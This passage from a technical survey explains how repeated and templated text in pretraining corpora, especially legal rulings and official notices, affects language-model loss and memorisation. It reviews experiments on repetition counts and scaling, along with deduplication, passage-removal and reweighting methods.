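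The 67% figure is less certain than it looks because the curve has three adjustable numbers and only six data points, some of which it misses by as much as 0.015. An error of that size could move the figure to anywhere between 62% and 72%. The largest model's compute-equivalent loss is the most sensitive to small errors because, by the paper's formula, that model is closest to the 2.365 floor. The paper instead describes the results for smaller models as less certain, on the grounds that their losses are closer to the floor.

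### Why a middling number of copies is worst

Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same peak in a much simpler model, a linear regression. It predicts a number from each example's visible features, but the true number also depends on hidden features. Across examples that appear once, the effects of the hidden features vary at random and mostly cancel out. But r copies of one example all have the same hidden features, so the regression fits their effect as if it were a general rule.

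The learner's expected error on new examples, as a multiple of the error that the hidden features make unavoidable, is

1 + tr[(Cᵤ + rC_d)⁻¹ (Cᵤ + r²C_d) (Cᵤ + rC_d)⁻¹]

Cᵤ and C_d are matrices summarising the visible features of the unrepeated and repeated examples, respectively, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The r² appears because all r copies push in the same direction. With r fresh examples, it would be only r.

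A rough calculation with this formula shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the learner is given 1,000 features, 20,000 examples appear once, and repeats make up 10% of the training set. The last column compares the avoidable error (the part after "1 +") with the avoidable error from training on an equally large set without repeats.

| Repeated examples | Copies of each | Increase in avoidable error |
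|---|---|---|
| 1,111 | 2 | about 10% |
| 111 | 20 | about 60% |
| 4 | about 550 | about 20% |

Repetition does the most harm at an intermediate number of copies, where each repeated example has a lot of weight and there are enough of them to distort the learner's predictions in many directions. With two copies each, no example has enough weight to do much harm. With 550 copies, each of the four repeated examples has enormous weight, but four examples can distort predictions in only four of 1,000 independent directions.

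In the loss formula from the first section, a document that appears 155 times likewise gets 155 times the weight of one that appears once. A pool of 4.5 million tokens may be large enough for that weight to affect much of what the model learns. Chudnovsky and colleagues describe the regression as a toy model that leaves out most features of real language models, so it shows how a peak can arise but can't predict where one will occur.

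### How the peak moves with model size

Larger models reached their highest loss with fewer copies of a larger pool of repeated data. According to the paper's abstract, the most damaging amount of repeated data grows faster than compute, but the fitted formula contradicts this. In the formula, the most damaging pool size is proportional to C^0.93, where C is compute, so ten times as much compute corresponds to a pool 8.5 times as large.

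The worst pool grows faster than the amount of training text. At a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, extra computation goes towards both a larger model and more text, so ten times the computation allows only about 3.2 times as many tokens.

This pattern can't continue forever, because the repeated text is always 10% of the total. As the worst pool takes up more of that 10%, the number of copies has to fall. By the fitted formula, the worst repeat count would be about 7 for a model with 8 billion parameters and would fall to 1, meaning no repetition, at about 62 billion. Chudnovsky and colleagues accept that the formula is not exact for very large models. Their largest model had 344 million parameters, so even the figure for 8 billion is little more than a guess.

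### Do larger models suffer more?

Kazdan and colleagues suggest that one reason repetition harms larger models more is that they treat more texts as repeats. To test this, they altered each of 1,000 web texts, for example by deleting 5% of its words, capitalising every other letter or translating it into Chinese, French or German. They then computed the gradient for each version, which is the direction in which training on it would move the model's parameters.

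In small models, a text's gradient depended mostly on surface features such as language and capitalisation. The gradients of a text and its altered version were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English texts. In more capable models, the two versions' gradients were clearly more similar. A court ruling and its official translation may therefore act as separate texts in a small model but almost as copies in a large one.

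Larger corpora also contain more texts with nearly the same content. Kazdan and colleagues computed embeddings for about 190 million documents from the deduplicated FineWeb-Edu corpus and measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour. This similarity rose slowly and predictably with sample size up to about a million documents, but much faster beyond 10 million. In a corpus of machine-written text, the faster rise began at about a tenth of that size.

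They then trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text repeatedly drawn from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. Small pools did little harm to the smallest models, but they raised the loss of larger models, and the effect grew with model size. A developer who tested such a pool only on small models would therefore underestimate the harm to a large one.

This last experiment doesn't show that larger models suffer because they recognise paraphrases. Kazdan and colleagues couldn't train models large enough to recognise them, so they used exact copies, which have identical gradients in a model of any size. A simpler explanation is that the larger models trained on more text from the same pools, so the largest saw each document about ten times as often as the smallest.

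Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, provide a way to calculate the effect of this difference. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared each with a model of the same size trained on the same amount of fresh text. The extra loss depended almost entirely on one quantity:

z = (R − 1)N/U

R is the number of epochs, N the number of parameters and U the number of distinct tokens, so z is the number of extra passes divided by the number of distinct tokens per parameter. The extra loss, measured per byte of text instead of per token, was about 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits. Similar models had a total loss of a little over 1 bit per byte.

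In the experiment by Kazdan and colleagues, N and R were each about ten times larger for the largest model than for the smallest, while U was the same. So z was about a hundred times larger, which would predict a steep increase in damage even if the models didn't recognise meaning.

The formula also agrees with the earlier finding that four epochs do little harm. With four epochs and 20 training tokens per parameter, a model has five distinct tokens per parameter, so z = 3/5 = 0.6. The predicted extra loss is about 0.01 bits per byte, or roughly 1% of the total.

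Larger models tolerate fewer repeats when the amount of distinct text is fixed, but not when it grows in proportion to model size. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens of web text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When they gave each model distinct text in proportion to its size, the best number stayed near 4 from 23 million parameters to 1.2 billion.

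### Repeating only part of the text

Chai and Xiong also tested partial repetition, which is closer to what happens when deduplication misses some documents. In one test, half of each model's training text consisted of eight copies of the same subset. On web text, this raised the loss by 0.032 bits per byte for a 45-million-parameter model and by 0.022 for a 1.2-billion-parameter model, with the same number of training tokens per parameter. With two copies instead of eight, the increase was at most about 0.004 at any model size.

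The penalty also shrinks with model size in Chudnovsky and colleagues' study when measured in ordinary loss. Converting their worst case with the fitted curve gives an increase of about 0.17 for the smallest model and 0.08 for the largest. Their compute-equivalent loss still rises with model size because a large model improves so slowly with further training that making up even a smaller penalty takes a greater share of its computation.

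Concentrating the repeats on fewer documents made them more harmful. Chai and Xiong compared two training sets with the same number of distinct tokens and the same number of repeats. In one, half of the text came from documents seen twice, and in the other, a third came from documents seen four times. The second gave a higher loss in all 18 paired runs, by an average of 0.004 bits per byte. The difference is small, but it suggests that builders who upsample should spread the repeats over many documents.

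The formula based on z overestimates the harm from partial repetition about fourfold, so Chai and Xiong fitted another that also includes the share of repeated text. The new formula covers up to 32 repeats and predicts that the harm keeps growing with more repeats. It therefore can't describe the recovery that Chudnovsky and colleagues saw at much higher repeat counts.

### One over-repeated domain

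If a corpus took in the same case-law collection from several providers, it would repeat case law much more than other text. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, tested this kind of repetition with code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text, mixing one domain at a time with web text that appeared only once. The distinct text from the domain made up 2.5%, 5% or 10% of the training tokens, and they showed it to the model one to seven times.

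| Domain | Showings with the lowest loss on new text from that domain |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5–6 |
| Code | 4–5 |
| Wikipedia | 3–4 |
| Medical | 3–4 |

The best number of repetitions hardly depended on the amount of distinct text, and it rose slightly with model size at a fixed number of training tokens per parameter. Li and colleagues kept the learning rate constant instead of lowering it towards the end of training. In a separate test, lowering it earlier made repetition harmful sooner, so the best numbers may be too high for the many training runs that lower the rate.

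The table also doesn't mean that a fourth showing is as good as fresh text. Each extra showing replaced web text, so a model could benefit just from training on more text from the domain. When Li and colleagues kept the domain's share of training constant, fresh text always gave a lower loss than repeats. For mathematics, the difference was small up to four showings, but for Wikipedia the loss rose sharply after two.

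In the mathematics runs, replacing distinct mathematics with a smaller set shown two or four times barely changed the loss on scientific papers and news. Over-repeating case law might therefore mainly make a model worse at case law. However, these runs showed documents at most four times, far below the 155 times that did the most damage in the experiment by Chudnovsky and colleagues. That experiment took its repeated documents and test documents from the same corpus, so its results don't show whether very heavy repetition in one domain would harm others.

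It is also unclear whether repetitive text, such as court rulings full of standard wording, can usefully be repeated more or less than other text. Li and colleagues found that domains with lower loss, whose text is easier to predict, benefited from more repeats. Chai and Xiong found almost the opposite when they trained a small model separately on each of seven sources. Under heavy repetition, loss rose fastest on the sources with the least varied mix of tokens. By 16 epochs, the loss on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen.

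Li and colleagues mixed in fresh web text, which may explain part of the disagreement. Their reported correlation of −0.94 is also based on only four domains. Neither study included legal text, so anyone building a legal corpus would have to test the effect of repetition on it directly.

### Near-copies in the test data

Such a test can mislead if the test documents have near-copies in the training data. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) measures this effect in models with 35 and 50 million parameters, trained with a small target collection shown up to 48 times. It uses a clean set of test texts and another that overlaps heavily with the collection.

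The smaller model's loss was 0.13 lower on the overlapping texts than on the clean ones after one showing, and 0.55 lower after 48. These differences mean that it typically gave the correct next token a probability about 1.1 and 1.7 times as high, respectively, on the overlapping texts. A 50-million-parameter model that never saw the collection had a loss 0.07 lower on the overlapping texts, so they were only slightly easier to begin with.

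This comes close to measuring repeated-text bias directly, since the model increasingly favours text that resembles what it has seen many times. It also means that a developer who tests a legal model on rulings with near-copies in the training data will overestimate how well the model handles new rulings.

### How much repetition is too much?

For web text, Chai and Xiong estimated how often a model can see part of its training text before the loss rises by more than 0.01 bits per byte. If f is the share of training tokens that come from the repeated part, the limit is about

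R = 2.7 × f^(−0.87)

This allows about five showings if the repeated part makes up half of the training tokens, about 20 if it makes up a tenth, and more if the share is smaller still. Sixteen copies of a single court ruling are too small a share of a corpus to measurably raise the overall loss, but they can be enough for a large model to memorise parts of the ruling. The Hubble models described earlier fit this pattern, since the inserted texts did not lower their scores on general benchmarks.

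These limits may be too strict for some training methods. Chai and Xiong trained without weight decay, a common technique that keeps parameters small and reduces the harm from repetition. They also measured only loss, not task performance, and their largest model had 2 billion parameters.

The controlled repetition in these experiments always used exact copies, but missed duplicates usually differ a little. The closest evidence is a test by Chai and Xiong, who split the same text into tokens slightly differently each time the model saw it. Increasing the number of epochs from 4 to 16 raised the loss by 0.218 bits per byte without this variation, but by only 0.054 with it. At four epochs or fewer, the variation made the results slightly worse.

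Small differences between copies may therefore reduce the effect of very heavy repetition. But the random splitting affected the whole text, while two versions of a court ruling may differ only in their headers and page numbers. Most of their passages would still be exact repeats, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

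## Do templated rulings and notices get too much weight?

Legal text can be repetitive even when a corpus contains no duplicate documents. Suppose a court issues 1,000 rulings of 2,000 words each that all include the same 200-word paragraph on the standard of review. That paragraph makes up 10% of the court's text. A model trains on it 1,000 times but on each ruling's own reasoning only once. A search for near-duplicate documents will find nothing to remove, because any two of the rulings have a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.05.

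Whether templated rulings and notices get too much weight depends on what the model is for, as with other repeated text. A developer who added the rulings to teach a general model legal reasoning gets less useful training text than the size of the collection suggests, because the model soon learns very little from a tenth of it.

Short official notices can instead get too little weight. They may consist almost entirely of standard wording, so deduplication can treat separate notices as copies and delete all but one.

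### How much official text is standard wording?

Even ordinary web text contains many repeated passages. Wang and colleagues removed near-duplicate documents from a web corpus, split the rest into sentences and counted how often each one occurred. Sentences that occurred more than 20 times still made up 16.7% of the text. In samples, the most frequent passages were mainly page templates, licence statements and advertisements, while the rarely repeated ones included normal paragraphs and quotations.

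Official documents can be far more repetitive. *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (Antoniou, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) presents a collection of a million decisions that Greek public bodies published on the national transparency platform. Annotators grouped some of the decisions by template, and the researchers used language models to separate the template from each document's own content in 100 pairs from these groups. GPT-5 classed 76% of the tokens as template on average, and the smaller GPT-5-mini classed 58%. These figures apply only to decisions already known to share a template.

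To check the results, the team swapped the content within each pair and measured how closely each rebuilt document matched the other original. The error was about 1% for GPT-5 and 2% for GPT-5-mini. A model could get a perfect score on this check by labelling everything as content. But GPT-5 had the lower error even though it labelled more of the text as template, so its figure of 76% is probably more accurate.

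Form rulings are also common in some courts. *Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels* (2025) starts with all 91,324 decisions of the Czech Constitutional Court from 1993 to September 2024. After consultation with the court's analysts, it leaves out the 62% that are no longer than 10,000 characters, which it describes as formal rejections on procedural grounds, such as a missed deadline. A model trained on all the decisions would learn that most complaints fail this way. That is true, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the court decides the complaints it accepts.

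### Why a similarity threshold fails in both directions

If two documents of equal length share a fraction t of their shingles, their Jaccard similarity is t/(2 − t). The averages for the Greek pairs, 58% and 76%, give similarities of 0.41 and 0.61. A search with a threshold of 0.8 would therefore keep both documents and both copies of the template. But the template's share varied between documents, with a standard deviation of 25 to 30 percentage points, so some pairs will share more than 89% of their shingles and count as duplicates, even though they record different decisions.

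Length makes a large difference. If two texts of n words differ only in k isolated words, and no five-word shingle recurs within a text, their similarity is

J = (n − 4 − 5k)/(n − 4 + 5k)

The table shows how long the texts must be before a search treats them as duplicates.

| Words that differ | Minimum length at a threshold of 0.8 | Minimum length at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 184 words | 384 words |
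| 10 | 454 words | 954 words |
| 20 | 904 words | 1,904 words |

Raising the similarity threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 protects notices up to about twice as long from removal, but it also leaves more copies of the template in the corpus. Lowering it removes more template text, but also more real cases.

A builder can avoid many of these errors by comparing case numbers, dates and courts before deleting anything. Two similar rulings with different case numbers probably come from separate cases, though one judgment can cover several joined cases.

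### Two Turkish legal corpora

In *HukukBERT*, Öztürk, Türkoğlu and Buz-Yalug (2026) describe a Turkish legal model that learns to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. They collected about 11 million documents, most of them from the Court of Cassation, Turkey's highest court for civil and criminal cases. They then used a MinHash search with a threshold of 0.90 to remove nearly 2 million of that court's decisions. The table gives the results for each type of court, with averages and percentages calculated from the paper's figures.

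| Source | Documents before | Average size before | Documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court of Cassation | 9,584,616 | 1.7 kB | 20.8% |
| Local courts | 526,432 | 8.7 kB | 9.6% |
| Regional appeal courts | 208,901 | 9.1 kB | 7.6% |
| Council of State | 329,862 | 8.0 kB | 2.9% |
| Constitutional Court | 21,185 | 20 kB | 0.8% |

The Court of Cassation decisions that the search removed averaged about 0.9 kB, or very roughly 110 words. Texts this short are especially likely to match because of a template. The number of separate cases among them depends partly on how the program compares texts. With five-word shingles, two 110-word texts can differ in at most one isolated word and still reach a similarity of 0.90. If the program compares sets of single words, and each text has 80 distinct words, they can differ in four. Öztürk and colleagues count identical and highly similar documents together,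 so the number of separate cases lost is unknown.

The court's decisions still made up 59% of the remaining text. Öztürk and colleagues expected the model to overfit to the repetitive sentence structures of appellate rulings, so they cut the court's text from 14.48 to 3.51 gigabytes. This removed another 6.2 million decisions, three times as many as the search for duplicates had removed.

The builders reduced the repetition of court formulas, but they also enlarged the smaller sources, apparently by adding exact copies of whole articles and theses. Articles from the bar association's journal rose from 1,981 to 19,810, exactly ten times as many, and theses rose from 152 to 3,800, exactly 25 times as many. In the Hubble experiments, 16 copies were enough for a large model to memorise a good deal of a text, although HukukBERT is a different kind of model and much smaller.

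HukukBERT scored 84.4% on a test of predicting missing legal terms, 5.6 percentage points above the next best model. The models differ in vocabulary, training text and training method, so this comparison can't show whether removing templated rulings helped.

Uğur, Göksu and colleagues (2026), in *Mecellem Models*, used embeddings to remove "near-duplicate legal templates" from another Turkish corpus. They treated two documents as duplicates if their embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a threshold of 0.75 for data preparation.

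The full pipeline reduced the corpus from 132.6 million documents to 72.2 million, but legal templates probably account for only a small part of this. The pipeline also removed exact copies, invalid records, unsuitable web pages and documents with unclear licences, and the paper doesn't break down the removals by source. Court decisions make up about 3.5 billion (3%) of the final 112.7 billion tokens, while general web text makes up 85%. HukukBERT's builders started with fewer than 10 million Court of Cassation decisions. If the Mecellem team started with a similar number, deleting all of them would explain only about a sixth of the 60.4 million removals.

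Embeddings can still produce false matches because they represent what a text is about, and two rulings on unpaid rent may be about nearly the same thing even if the parties and sums differ. Someone would have to check by hand whether a threshold of 0.95 separates such rulings.

Uğur and colleagues also describe a filter for repetitive wording, which rejects a text if its distinct dictionary forms number less than 50% of the words analysed. The filter can detect a document that repeats itself, but not a form ruling that recurs in thousands of other documents if the wording within the ruling is varied.

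### Boilerplate patterns and source weights in the Common Pile

In the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues used hand-written search patterns to remove page numbers, preambles, licence statements and similar text from US government publications and from documents on Regulations.gov, a federal website for proposed rules. They did not apply these patterns to case law or patents. The government publications shrank from 74.5 to 36.1 gigabytes, but the number of documents fell by only 21%, so much of the reduction probably came from removing text within documents.

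Patterns are safer than a similarity threshold because they can remove a known formula without deleting the facts of the case. But someone has to write them for every source and check that they don't remove anything useful, which is a lot of work for a collection that covers hundreds of courts.

The builders also changed how often the model saw each source in a training run of a trillion tokens.

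| Source | Size after filtering | Times used | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 661.1 GB | 0.25 | 4.1% |
| Government publications | 36.1 GB | 0.25 | 0.2% |
| Case law | 77.5 GB | 1 | 1.9% |
| Regulations.gov | 5.1 GB | 6 | 0.8% |

Patents made up 36% of the filtered text but 4.1% of the training tokens. Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each large source and lowered the weights of sources whose models did badly on general benchmarks. They assumed that small sources were high quality, which is why Regulations.gov got 24 times the weight of other government publications. They point out that patents have unusual wording and repetition, but they did not set the weights by measuring how templated each source was.

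The final 38 billion tokens of training contained none of these four sources. Since memorisation fades after a text stops appearing, this probably reduced how much of their wording the finished model could reproduce.

### Counterfactual memorisation

One way to measure what a model learns from a particular ruling is to compare models trained with and without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the counterfactual memorisation of a text x as

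mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy is the share of tokens for which the model's most probable prediction is correct. For each of three datasets, the team trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of roughly 2 million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from that of about 300, so the researchers could score every document without retraining a model for each one.

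An announcement written in capital letters scored 0.65, and a news report about a suspended student scored 0.28. Two pages about stock options, which shared a template but named different companies and prices, each scored 0.036. Among about 38,000 documents with near-duplicates, those with more near-duplicates tended to score lower (correlation −0.39).

Templated documents score low because a model can learn their wording from other documents. Suppose a notice has 20 near-copies. A random quarter of the corpus that excludes the notice still has a 99.7% chance (1 − 0.75²⁰) of containing at least one of them, so a model trained on that quarter predicts the standard wording almost as well as a model trained on the notice itself.

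A notice can also have a low score even when models have memorised most of its details. Suppose a notice has 180 tokens of standard wording, which every model predicts equally well, and 20 tokens of names, dates and sums. If models trained on the notice predict 60% of these details correctly and other models predict 5%, the notice's score is only (20/200) × (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.055.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, showed that low scores can accompany more copying. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. Some records were unique, while others came in five versions whose answers differed by a token or two.

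| Type of record | Increase in loss when the record is left out | Similarity of generated answer to original (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | 1.41 | 0.07 |
| With near-duplicates | 0.50 | 0.36 |

The models reproduced a record's answer much more closely when the record had near-duplicates, yet leaving out such a record had about a third of the effect of leaving out one without them. The near-duplicates in this experiment had almost the same content, whereas notices from one template report different events. The result is therefore better evidence about a template's shared wording than about the details filled into it.

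Zhang and colleagues also measured how much one training document affects predictions on another. Each templated document had little effect on predictions for others from the same template, because many similar documents shared the influence. Deleting a single templated ruling would therefore hardly change a model. To measure the effect of the template, researchers would have to leave out every document that uses it, but both these studies left out documents at random.

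### Removing passages instead of documents

The method of Wang and colleagues works on passages, so it can reduce standard wording without deleting whole rulings. It splits documents at line breaks and sentence ends and counts identical passages across the whole corpus. In ordinary text, it replaces numbers, dates and prices with placeholders before counting. For a passage with C occurrences and a length of L characters, the number of copies it initially keeps is

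T = 1 + (C × 0.97^(C−1) − 1) × (1 − L/512)

rounded up. It keeps one copy of any passage of 512 characters or more. The table shows some results.

| Occurrences | Copies kept at 100 characters | Copies kept at 300 characters | Copies kept at 512 characters or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 33 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rule treats a few copies of a short passage as normal quotation or reuse, and hundreds of copies as a template.

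Wang and colleagues based the curve on pipelines that search each shard of a corpus separately and delete every copy of a passage that occurs more than once in that shard. Rare passages mostly survive this, but very common ones can disappear from the corpus. *Olmo 3* used 56 shards to remove repeated boilerplate. If its pipeline worked this way and its documents were spread at random across the shards, a formula with 1,000 copies would almost certainly have vanished. The new rule always keeps at least one copy.

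The FineWeb-Edu experiment described earlier is only weak evidence that the new rule is better than the older method. Searching each shard for repeated passages after removing near-duplicate documents scored 52.8, and the new rule scored 52.9. On web pages containing code, the new rule raised the average from 38.0 to 41.4, but the baseline there was no further deduplication. Neither experiment used a legal corpus.

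If the method were used on court rulings, it would keep only one copy of any formula that occurs more than about 170 times. Thousands of rulings could then lose their paragraph on the standard of review, as happened in the German Commons, and a model trained on them might learn to skip from the facts to the outcome.

The placeholders could also cause real information to be lost. Suppose thousands of rulings contain the sentences "The defendant is ordered to pay the claimant 12,500 euros with interest from 3 March 2021. The defendant bears the costs of the proceedings." Only the sum and date vary, so the program would count all versions as the same text. Together the sentences exceed the method's 100-character minimum for deletions, so it would delete them, along with the amount awarded, from nearly every ruling. Someone adapting the method for legal text should probably turn off the placeholders,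 at least for the operative part of a ruling.

### Lower weights instead of deletion

SoftDedup, a method from He and colleagues, keeps every document in the corpus but gives less weight to those with common wording. The researchers first train a simple model that predicts each token from the three before it. They use it to compute p(x), the geometric mean of the probabilities of a document's tokens, and give the document a weight proportional to (1/p(x))^T. T controls how strongly common wording reduces the weight. In their main test, they sorted the documents into 20 groups and gave the least common group ten times the weight of the most common one.

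Models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion tokens from RedPajama's web pages, averaged 36.8% accuracy over 12 tasks. Removing near-duplicates raised this to 37.4%, and reweighting raised it to 38.6%. Removal did better than reweighting on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. Reweighting also helped on two corpora that had already been deduplicated.

This approach suits notices better than deletion because it keeps every case. It can also reduce the weight of form rulings that are not similar enough to count as near-duplicates. However, each document gets a single weight, so a ruling with an important new argument may lose weight because the rest of it is standard wording. A tenfold range is also small compared with the number of documents that can share a template. Even at the lowest weight, 10,000 notices from one template count as much as 1,000 documents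 from the least common group.

A more precise option would be to keep the standard wording as context but leave most of its tokens out of the loss. The input would still contain the complete ruling, but training would concentrate on the case-specific parts. These studies did not test this option, which would require a reliable way to label boilerplate.

Limiting the size of a source, as HukukBERT does, is simpler. This reduces the share of the whole collection taken up by a court's standard paragraphs, but not their share of the court's own text. If they make up 10% of that text, they will still make up about 10% of a random sample from it.

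Selecting by length can change that balance, but the right cut-off differs between courts. The 10,000-character minimum kept 38% of the Czech decisions, but it would remove most decisions of the Turkish Court of Cassation, which average less than 2 kB.

### Do templates change what a model writes?

None of these studies varied the amount of boilerplate in legal text and then examined what the model wrote. The claim that templated rulings bias a model towards their wording or usual outcomes is therefore an inference from the data's composition and from general experiments on repetition.

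*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024), which examines recurring grammatical patterns in text written by the language model OLMo, provides some indirect support. About 75% of these patterns also occurred in the model's pre-training data, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences, and the patterns tended to be frequent there. This suggests that models reuse common patterns from their training data, but it does not show that reducing a pattern's frequency would change the output. The study also did not focus on legal text.

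An experiment by Kandpal and colleagues on the order of training data is the closest thing to a controlled test with official text. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens, and patents made up two-thirds of the text in the first third of training. Over the whole run, it was trained on about 248 billion tokens of patents, compared with 43 billion for a similar model trained on the usual mixture. The two models' average scores on 11 benchmarks were almost the same, at 53.5 and 53.8.

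Heavy early exposure to patents therefore did little lasting harm to general abilities. But the last third of training emphasised the builders' best sources, which may have offset some of the damage. The benchmarks tested knowledge, common sense and coding, so they would not have detected a tendency to write like a patent.
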